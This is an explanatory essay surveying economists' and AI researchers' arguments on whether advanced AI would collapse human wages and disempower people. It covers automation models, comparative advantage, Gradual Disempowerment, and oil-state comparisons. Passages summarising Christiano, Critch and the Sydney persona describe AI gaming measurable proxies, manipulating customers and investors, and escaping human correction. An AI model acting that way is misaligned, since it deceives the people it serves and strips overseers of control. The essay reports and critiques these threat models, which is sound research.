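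### Barnett's forecast

Barnett uses the same kind of production function to make a forecast. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and defines it as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical work and tasks that do not exist yet.

In the first years, the bottleneck might be ordinary equipment. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. If AGI workers multiply faster than the railways and factories they need, each additional worker adds less and wages fall. But AGI could also build railways and do research, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly keep rising for many years.

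He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarce land and energy start to determine wages again, as they did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when most people lived close to subsistence.

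Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. In making these estimates, Barnett already allowed for laws that might protect workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and the chance that technology will keep making human work more valuable. But the argument about physical limits does little to support the dates, because it applies over thousands of years and technology may still have a long way to go in 2125. A two-thirds probability within a century requires assuming either that AGI speeds up progress so much that the limits arrive early, or that shortages outpace invention long before then. Barnett is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people may have income from investments, public benefits or charity.

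The forecast also depends heavily on adding human and machine labour together as H + M, which treats them as perfect substitutes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes economies in which machines could produce everything without people, but people still add something that machines do not. In a simple example, output is K + √(K × L), where K now includes all machines and L is human labour. With 100 people and 100 machines, the wage is 0.5 and people earn a quarter of output. With 100 people and 10,000 machines, the wage is ten times higher, at 5, although people earn less than a twentieth of output. Machines that can do every job are therefore not necessarily perfect substitutes for the people who do those jobs now, and a small difference in quality that customers care about could be enough to keep wages high.

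### A collapse before full automation

Wages could also collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. As computing improves, machines can do tasks further up the list. In their model, workers can do any task, and the tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits total output.

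As an extreme case, suppose a product requires 100 different tasks. Each takes a person or a machine an hour, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. There are 100 workers and 900 machines.

| Tasks that machines can do | Products made per hour | Wage, in products per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 89 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| 91 | 10 | 0.01 |
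| 100 | 10 | 0.01 |

For a long time, automation is very good for workers. When machines can do 80 tasks, each product needs only 20 hours of human work, and many machines sit idle because there are too few people to do the remaining tasks. Wages are high because workers are the bottleneck. Once machines can do more than 90 tasks, however, all the machines are busy and workers are no longer scarce. Some workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. The wage falls by about nine tenths, to what it was when people did everything by hand, even though no machine can do the last nine tasks.

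In Korinek and Suh's own model, tasks can partly substitute for one another, so wages rise, peak and decline along a curve. If the amounts of labour and capital are fixed, then once automation passes a threshold, labour is again no longer scarce and earns only what capital earns.

Building more machines can raise wages again, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Suppose that machines in the example can do 91 tasks and investors increase the number of machines from 900 to 1,100. Workers become the bottleneck again, and the wage jumps to 0.11, higher than ever. But if machines can do all 100 tasks, the wage stays at 0.01 however many machines there are. Korinek and Suh prove that in their model, wages collapse under full automation no matter how much people save.

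They simulate four futures. If automation continues at its traditional pace and machines can never do some tasks, wages rise about as they have over the past century. If machines can do everything within twenty years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster than in the first future, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) find a similar dip and recovery in a different model, but warn that the recovery "can easily take generations".

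The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh think there may well be, since a brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Even then, society might choose to reserve some tasks for people, such as the work of judges and priests, even if machines could do them.

### The rising sea

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson explains why the change might be sudden by picturing all tasks as a landscape. The high ground is made up of tasks where people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing. The sea covers the tasks that machines do best, and it rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

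When machines take over more tasks, people lose that work, but the tasks still left to people become more valuable. The mass-produced car lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. According to Hanson, the gains have mostly outweighed the losses so far.

If jobs range evenly from easy to hard for machines, each small improvement in machines costs a few jobs. If a vast number of jobs are about equally hard, an equally small improvement can cost all of them at once when machines reach that level. Hanson expected many jobs to be clustered in this way near human-level ability, because he thought the first machines of that kind would be computer copies of human brains, and so would be about as good as people at most things. He argued that if machines took over even the hardest jobs, most people could not live on what their work earned.

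J. Storrs Hall, the author of the book *Beyond AI*, replied on the site of the Foresight Institute, a think tank for emerging technologies, that the plateau slopes. A machine that can do a housemaid's work is still a long way from one that can do a rocket scientist's, and he expected getting from one to the other to take at least a decade and perhaps two. He also noted that robot brains were improving faster than robot bodies, so office workers might lose their jobs while manual workers were still cheaper than robots. Today's AI systems are not copied brains, which also weakens Hanson's reason for expecting them to become as good as people at everything at about the same time. But even a ten-year transition would be fast compared with a forty-year career.

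Hanson's landscape and Korinek and Suh's threshold both imply that rising wages are poor evidence of safety, because wages would rise before a collapse too. This also makes the view hard to test, since a pessimist can say it predicts the past two centuries of rising pay, and only a very late stage of automation would prove it wrong.

### A boom that makes later generations poorer

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us*, describe a way for automation to lower wages without full automation or a shortage of land. Journals rejected the paper for years as too conjectural, by the account of one of its authors, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*

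In the model Kotlikoff describes, firms produce output from software and physical capital. People work when young, either writing code or doing a job that needs no code, such as the priesthood. They save part of their pay, live on the savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. Then a technical advance makes code last longer.

At first, more durable code benefits almost everyone. It is worth more, so firms hire more coders at higher pay. Some priests become coders, and the remaining priests can charge more too. The young save more, which pays for more equipment, and output grows. But as old code piles up, new coders compete with programs written by people who have retired or died, and their pay falls. Because the young supply the economy's savings, lower pay now means less equipment later, and the loss of equipment can outweigh the gain from better code. If it does, output eventually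 settles below its old level, and people are worse off than if the code had never improved.

Kotlikoff presents this as a problem of demand, in which people cannot afford what the robots make. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, distinguishes it more carefully from a collapse in demand, which happens if most people have no money and the few who do have all they want, so firms cut production. In *Robots Are Us*, output shrinks instead because savings fall, which reduces the capital stock.

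The result therefore depends on who saves. If parents left their wealth to their children, or if companies kept reinvesting their profits, the equipment would not have to run down. The model does not support the Malthusian race, in which machines multiply without limit, because its result requires capital to shrink. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that an invention can make a country richer for a generation and poorer afterwards. Except in extreme cases, Kotlikoff also expects the economy to settle at a lower level rather than collapse, which would reduce incomes without necessarily leaving people destitute.

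*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) uses a related model and finds that better robots are more likely to harm the young when people save little and when customers readily switch to goods that robots can make. For some parameter values, small improvements in robots make people poorer in the long run, while large ones make them richer. In both papers, redistribution can prevent the losses. Benzell and colleagues warn that cruder measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, can make matters worse.

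### How far people resemble horses

The horse's history fits these models well in one respect, because machines raised the demand for horses for decades before replacing them. Hanson notes that the first improvements in transport, such as better carriages, made horses more useful. Someone extrapolating the trend in 1900 would have predicted still more horses. The decline was also quite slow, about 2% a year in Britain between 1901 and 1924. Much of it could come from breeding fewer foals rather than slaughter, and Korinek and Stiglitz imagine the human population shrinking in a similarly undramatic way.

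The analogy between workers and horses is weaker for skills. A working horse was used mostly for pulling, so one invention that pulled more cheaply was enough to replace it. People can cook, negotiate, teach, and learn trades that did not exist when they were born. Machines would have to match people in nearly everything they can do for pay to put them in the horse's position, or at least in enough of it that the remaining tasks could not employ everyone.

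Horses also had no income except what their owners spent on them, and owners kept them only for profit or pleasure. Kotlikoff says that there were 25 million working horses a century ago and that fewer than 7 million are left, almost all of them "out to pasture and on the dole". People, unlike horses, can own land or shares in the companies that make the machines, and live on the income. They can also vote for pensions and benefits. But many people own very little and depend on their wages. If those wages fell below the price of food and they received no benefits, they would have little more to live on than the horses had.

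## The view that human work would keep its value

A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. Some writers expect people to stay in work for the same reason, even after machines can do every job better.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour an AI system with a robot body can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The machine is far better at both. But in the time each takes to make a repair, the machine could write two reports and the person only one, so she has the comparative advantage in repairs. If she spends an hour making a repair that the machine would otherwise have made, the machine has time to write two more reports, whereas she could have written only one in that hour.

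Her pay depends on the price of the machine's time, even though her comparative advantage stays the same. If an AI hour costs $1, a repair by the machine costs two cents, so nobody will pay her more than two cents an hour. If AI time is so scarce that an hour costs $1,000, the same repair costs $20, and she can earn up to $20 an hour.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people and machines can gain from trading, but not that people can live on the gains. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon writes that the principle determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. He notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone. Whether people could live on their wages depends on how scarce computing capacity is.

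Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that AI systems would always face constraints, so some tasks would always be worth leaving to people. His main evidence is historical. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport and communications have brought less skilled workers into competition with vast numbers of more able people, yet the less skilled workers' incomes rose. He also points out that workers have received 50–60% of income for at least 200 years, even though machines now do almost everything that people did for a living in 1800.

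But those more capable competitors were people, who also had to eat, so they could not keep wages below subsistence for long. One reader of Tabarrok's work estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, but about 20 minutes to produce a new AI worker.

In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok replies to Barnett's wage article for Epoch AI and to other critics. He concedes that high wages are not guaranteed but gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses.

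The first is that machines and people are not perfect substitutes. To be perfect substitutes in Tabarrok's sense, machines would need the same advantage over people in every task. An AI system that replaces 1,000 programmers but only two economists would not be one. Even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for one another. He argues that engines, by contrast, were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in.

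This strengthens the earlier objection to Barnett's model, but it is not enough to protect wages. In the example, the machine is 100 times better than the person at reports and only 50 times better at repairs, so the two are not perfect substitutes. She still earns just two cents when AI hours are cheap. Tabarrok himself accepts that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

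His second reason is that people can use new technology, as a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't. In the example, a tool that lets the person make ten repairs an hour raises her maximum pay from two cents to 20, provided it doesn't also help the machine. Tractors raised farmers' pay partly because tractors needed drivers. The third reason, a separate argument about demand, is that people own the machines and will spend the profits on things people make.

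Tabarrok also describes a worst case that would prove him wrong, in which robots of roughly human intelligence are cheap enough to replace many workers but do little to speed up invention or raise incomes. He considers this possible but unlikely.

### Work that machines cannot do yet

People have a stronger position while there are necessary tasks that machines cannot do at any price, as in the earlier example of a product that requires 100 tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that people might keep some tasks because AI is unreliable. If firms cannot trust AI systems with important decisions, they have to keep people in those roles, and human judgement becomes the bottleneck.

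In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate how such bottlenecks might affect pay by 2030. Their working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. They divide workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all other occupations, such as construction. In their model, AI takes over only cognitive tasks. Because the model treats tasks as complementing each other, cheaper office work makes an electrician's work more valuable.

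In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, GDP is 32% higher, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Electricians do very well in this scenario, but workers as a whole do not. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If it would have stayed at 60% without AI, total pay is 1.32 × 45/60, or about 99% of what it would have been. All the extra output goes to owners of capital.

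In the other two scenarios, GDP is 1.6% and 8.3% higher by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply something close to the middle one. In the model's long run, when workers have finished changing occupations and investors have built more machines, everyone earns the same wage, which is typically higher than it would have been without AI. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. The electrician's raise, for example, assumes that robots don't learn to do wiring.

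### When the last bottleneck goes

Restrepo (2025) asks in *We Won't be Missed* what happens to wages after machines can do everything. (Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that computers can do any task if they have enough capacity, and that capacity grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. Energy production is probably a bottleneck. A task is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

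In his model, machines eventually take on every bottleneck task. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that machines should write the reports and leave repairs to people. But if repairs are a bottleneck, the number that people can make would limit the whole economy, however many reports the machines wrote. Machines therefore do both, and their costs set the price of a repair. In general, a worker in such a job earns

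wage = A × C

where A is what a unit of computing capacity earns elsewhere in the economy and C is the number of units needed to do her work. In the repair example, the unit is an AI hour, A is $1 and C is one fiftieth, which gives two cents.

Wages do not fall to zero, because the computing capacity that a worker saves has other uses, but they stop rising with output. As computing capacity grows, output grows in proportion while people's contribution stays about the same, so labour's share of income tends to zero. The same limit applies to supplementary work. People keep these jobs only where they cost less than the computing that would replace them, so hospitality might offer steady work without a continuing rise in pay.

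Workers' total wages can rise even as their share of income shrinks, and Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people did before it, they would produce as much as they did then. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages after AGI. If the zone produced more than this, the move would raise total output, but that is impossible in his model because a competitive market already maximises output. The workers' wages after AGI must therefore be at least as high as their wages before it.

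The argument works only if computing capacity and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machines for them if they were scarce. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would help to increase the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise. Workers who pay rent and receive none could still become worse off, because that total could rise while wages fell.

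In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast about the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell similarly objects that people who leave to start their own economy might find that the machines have already used all the wood. He gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71% after discussing Restrepo's model.

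In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already use many machines. These workers could lose from further automation even if full automation left them better off than they would be with none. Thompson and his co-authors note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

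The path to full automation also affects who loses. In Restrepo's model, if computing capacity is the main constraint, firms automate each task only when they have enough capacity to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If the main constraint is what AI systems can do, each breakthrough can suddenly disrupt an occupation. A worker with one task left that machines cannot do may earn a large premium, but she loses that premium as soon as machines can do the task.

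### How scarce computing might be

By Restrepo's figures, human brains still have far more computing capacity than machines. All the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second. One brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have thousands to millions of times the computers' capacity. Even another thousandfold increase in machine capacity, like the one since 2007, would leave people well ahead. Restrepo cites estimates that machines could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

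These figures may overstate how safe labour is, because a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's capacity. If a program could do an accountant's work with a thousandth of the computation her brain performs, the most she could earn would also be a thousandth of the estimate based on her whole brain.

Neil Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. But better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold gain. Chips could therefore remain scarce while the work they do becomes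 very cheap.

Even when machines can do a task, people may be cheaper for a long time. Thompson and his co-authors cite an analysis of jobs that computer-vision systems could already do, such as checking things by eye. It estimated that hiring people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Whether the labour share would reach zero

Restrepo assumes that machines multiply without limit. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel also expect labour's share of income to go to zero, in an essay that draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's work on capital and inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht replies in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that this would require unusual conditions.

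Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income from its historical 30–40% to perhaps 60% or 70%. He argues that the share can approach 100% only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. The second route requires firms to replace workers with machines more readily than most estimates suggest they do now, and investors to keep finding new machines worth buying.

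Suppose investors want a return of 3% a year for waiting, and progress is so fast that a machine loses 30% of its value each year. A new machine must then earn 33% of its price every year. If there are already so many machines that a new one would earn less than this, investors stop adding to the stock, and labour keeps some of its share. Albrecht concludes that the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes AI harder to accumulate.

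But machines lose value quickly because newer ones do the same work for less. In Hanson's example, the machine must earn about 40% of its price each year, a higher required return than Albrecht's, yet its rent halves every two years. Obsolescence can limit the money invested in machines while the work they do keeps growing. Albrecht also mostly sets aside perfect substitution, the case that worries pessimists most. His argument is therefore better evidence against a labour share of zero than against low wages.

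Benzell takes a position between these views. He gives a more than 90% chance that the labour share will fall to something like 5–20% within a century of AGI, but less than a 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. One of his reasons is that some services require a human by definition. In the Jewish ceremony of *pidyon haben*, parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. His co-host, Andrey Fradkin, could easily imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether it counted.

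### Work that people want other people to do

Religious ceremonies are a small part of the economy, but a preference for human work could extend much further. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues this in *AI and the Human Condition*, another reply to Trammell and Patel. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds their logic sound but expects people to keep preferring human-made content and human connection even if AI can do every job.

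Sport is the clearest example. Chess programs are much cheaper and stronger than the best players, yet people still play chess professionally. Neil Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine computers replacing athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement.

Demand for such work could grow as machines make other things cheaper. Tabarrok observes that Google made many people far more productive, but they spend little of the extra income on Google. They spend it on restaurants and health care, where human work is still expensive. If factories made food, clothes and furniture almost free, people could spend most of their money on one another's time.

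But the preference for human work may be weaker in medicine than in sport. Restrepo asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the world's best therapists, knew her perfectly and was always available. Parents would be even less likely to refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Even if people still preferred humans in a few occupations, those occupations might not employ everyone. Dillon notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but Europe has about 90% fewer than in 1890.

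Demand for human services also requires customers with money. Suppose people receive 100 units of income a year from the machines they own, and spend 30% of all their income, including wages, on one another's services. Total human income is then about 143, of which 43 is wages. If income from the machines falls to 10, wages fall to about 4, even though people like human services as much as before. Tabarrok's third reason for optimism therefore depends on people continuing to own the machines, and one of his readers doubted that they would.

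If income from machines fell to zero, people could still teach one another's children and mend one another's roofs, using whatever land and materials they had left. But they couldn't buy anything from the machines unless they made something that the machines, or whoever controlled them, would accept in exchange.

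## The view that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

A government that fights its wars with conscripts has a reason to vaccinate and educate the children who will later serve, whether or not its ministers care about children. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of what people get from governments, markets and cultures depends on those institutions needing them, and that AI could remove that need.

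Their worry is less about wages than about influence, so it would remain even if everyone had a comfortable income. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
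3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

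Kulveit and colleagues call an institution, such as a parliament or a market, "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Aligning each AI system with its operator would not be enough to align institutions in this sense. A newspaper's AI may do exactly what the publisher asks, and a ministry's AI exactly what the minister asks, while readers lose influence over the newspaper and voters over the ministry.

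### Being needed

Most of the farmers, shippers and baristas who help supply a customer's cup of coffee have never met her. They supply her because she can pay, and she can pay mostly because someone else needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and workers' pay is about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If machines did the work and people had less to spend, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes and boycotts would also lose much of their force.

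Governments need people to pay taxes and to work as soldiers, police officers and clerks. Even a dictator has to keep the secret police on his side. If he harms the families his soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow him or stand aside while others do. An individual officer can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove both dangers.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 podcast that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them political power had stronger armies and economies, rather than because rulers became more enlightened.

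Culture also depends on people, though less obviously, because ideas that destroy their followers tend to disappear with them. A sect that forbade eating, for example, would die out. But if AI systems can also adapt ideas and pass them on, an idea might spread without keeping its human followers alive. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

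Being needed has often protected people less well than Duvenaud suggests. Plantation owners, for example, needed their slaves but still abused them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) to support the link between public schooling and the state's dependence on its citizens. But Paglayan argues that rulers often expanded schooling after violent unrest to teach children obedience. Being needed seems to protect people mainly when they can withhold what others need, by striking, deserting or emigrating.

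Governments also look after many people whose work they do not need. Most pensioners have stopped working and will never fight in a war, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This suggests that the vote gives people some power even when the state does not need their labour. A defender of the thesis could reply that the state still needs the cooperation of workers, officials and soldiers, who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population that had nothing else to withhold, because no such population has existed.

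### Four pressures on companies

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that could lead companies to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. The most familiar is competition, which also appears in Hendrycks's argument. Suppose a regional insurer requires a manager to approve every large claim, while a rival lets an AI system decide within seconds. If the system is good enough, the insurer will lose customers unless it removes the manager. Removing her would save her salary, but it would also remove a person who could refuse.

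The rival can also expand faster. When a storm brings ten times the usual number of claims, the rival can run more copies of its software that afternoon, whereas a human assessor takes years to train. Investors who want fast growth will prefer the rival even if the two companies are equally profitable today.

Regulation can also favour machines, as with the two courier firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect this advantage to last because AI may change faster than regulators can respond and its workings are hard to inspect. They exaggerate when they write that AI operates in a regulatory vacuum, since the European Union and China already have binding rules for it, as Jedlička points out. But rules about safety or content do not make software subject to payroll tax, so they may leave the difference in cost largely unchanged.

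The remaining pressure is that people may stop learning skills before machines can do the work. Suppose a course in claims assessment costs a student $60,000 and raises her pay by $10,000 a year. The course is a good investment over a long career, but if she thinks machines will take over the work five years after she graduates, she can expect to lose $10,000 by enrolling. The insurer reasons the same way and closes its trainee scheme. Ten years later, it has too few assessors and has to buy the software, even if the software is worse than everyone expected. This pressure partly corrects itself, because scarce assessors can ask for higher pay, which makes the course worth taking again. It is more likely to persist if the software is already an acceptable substitute.

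Governments face similar pressures. A state that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind one that does not, and software that does an official's job costs less, runs all night and can't be bribed. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by MacInnes and co-authors (2024) that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### From the economy to the state and culture

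People's influence over one institution partly depends on their influence over the others, so losing influence over one could make it harder to use the others to correct it. Ordinarily, if companies stop serving people, voters can elect a government that makes them, and if the government fails, journalists and protesters can object.

Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and the other 20 by taxing companies. A general strike that halves people's earnings and spending costs it 40 units, while companies that threaten to move half their business abroad put only 10 at risk. Now suppose AI does most of the work, so that 20 units come from people and 80 from companies. The same strike costs the government 10 units, and the same threat from companies puts 40 at risk. The constitution and the voting system are unchanged, but if the government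 can't satisfy both groups, it now has a strong financial reason to favour the companies.

The companies can also spend their money on culture by buying newspapers, sponsoring festivals and supplying the AI assistants through which people follow the news. By then, some voters have AI friends or partners, and may see a proposed limit on AI as an attack on someone they love. A party that promises to tax automation therefore loses votes. The tax stays low, companies replace more workers, and even less of the government's revenue comes from people. Some of these links already exist. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

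The government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for their livelihood, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicted that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get a higher income would be to persuade the government to give their group more. If the total were fixed, any group's gain would come out of another group's income. He thinks a state could not tolerate protest from a third of its population all day, every day, and would restrict civil liberties. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since it would not need them to go to work.

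Wiblin saw a tension in the claim that people are losing their power yet can cause so much trouble that the state has to suppress them. Duvenaud accepted this description. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the suppression works, and so on how automated the police and army have become. Duvenaud also conceded that citizens might campaign together to increase the total available, so that one group's gain need not be another's loss.

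Even if every link in the chain is real, people need not lose all their influence. Suppose they lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and the effects on politics and culture make them lose another 5, then 2.5, and so on. Their total loss would approach 20 points. But if the first loss of 10 points led to a second of 11, and each later loss grew in the same way, they would eventually have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe many such loops but do not estimate how strong they are. They make a good case that losses could spread, but a weaker one that the losses would become total and permanent.

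### Christiano and Critch

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by observing that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure but badly for the goals people actually have. A police force can lower the number of reported burglaries by preventing burglaries or by discouraging victims from reporting them. An AI system that tries millions of strategies to lower the number will find whatever works best, which may be to hide burglaries rather than prevent them.

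Christiano expects the same gap to open elsewhere. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in these companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had influence. People could patch the worst failures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Educated observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because people would in fact be growing richer in the meantime. Some countries might slow these changes, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

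Christiano describes AI that does not do what people want, because its designers could only specify a poor substitute. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if that problem were solved. Their claim is therefore stronger than Christiano's and needs more support from economics and political science.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway state would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow period might be short. He said it was unclear whether anyone would care what happened in 2048 and 2049 if machines had enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050. He focused on that period because he thought it was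 the last chance to change course. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more emphasis on competition between companies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the best known, companies automate their management to make decisions faster. They then prefer dealing with other fully automated companies, because human negotiators take days to answer. Eventually a toolmaker sells to a robot manufacturer, which sells to a mine, which sells its metal to the toolmaker. Critch calls this a "production web". If human customers stopped buying, sales within the web would continue, so its companies would have no commercial reason to protect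 human well-being.

These companies may still have human shareholders. An automated company that serves its shareholders faithfully could join the same web, produce just as efficiently and pay them the profits. So efficiency alone does not explain why companies in the web would neglect people. Growth might explain it, because companies that reinvested all their profits would outgrow those that paid them out, as in the example of the two shops. But shareholders usually expect to be paid eventually, and the story needs a reason why they could never insist on it.

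### The intelligence curse and oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of some countries with valuable minerals to have bad governments and poor citizens. A ruler who can sell oil has little need for a skilled workforce, so he has less reason to build schools than a ruler who depends on his people's output. Drago and Laine argue that AI could give every government and large company a similar source of income. Once machines produced most of the value, those in power would no longer have an incentive to invest in ordinary people. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate more senior jobs.

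Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on such income rather than on taxes from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison. Citizens who pay little tax take less interest in how the government spends its money, and the government can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The evidence that oil weakens democracy is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for representation, oil money pays for repression, and oil wealth does not bring the education and specialised jobs that usually accompany economic growth.

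Comparing countries can mislead, because oil producers may have been prone to dictatorship for other reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), instead followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases starting before they produced any oil. They found no general tendency for reliance on oil or minerals to make a country less democratic, and if anything, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

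Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view combines two eras. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of the industry and kept far more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after that change.

If they are right, AI's effect on democracy may depend on who collects the profits. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If private companies kept the profits, the government would still need to tax someone, and the main danger might be that it served those companies instead of its citizens. The finding also concerns dictatorships that remain dictatorships, rather than democracies that collapse. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it discovered oil, and it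 remains one.

In another respect, though, the danger from AI is probably greater than the comparison with oil states suggests. Oil states have always needed people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those people too. The comparison supports relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment, since some oil monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government.

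### Duvenaud's estimate

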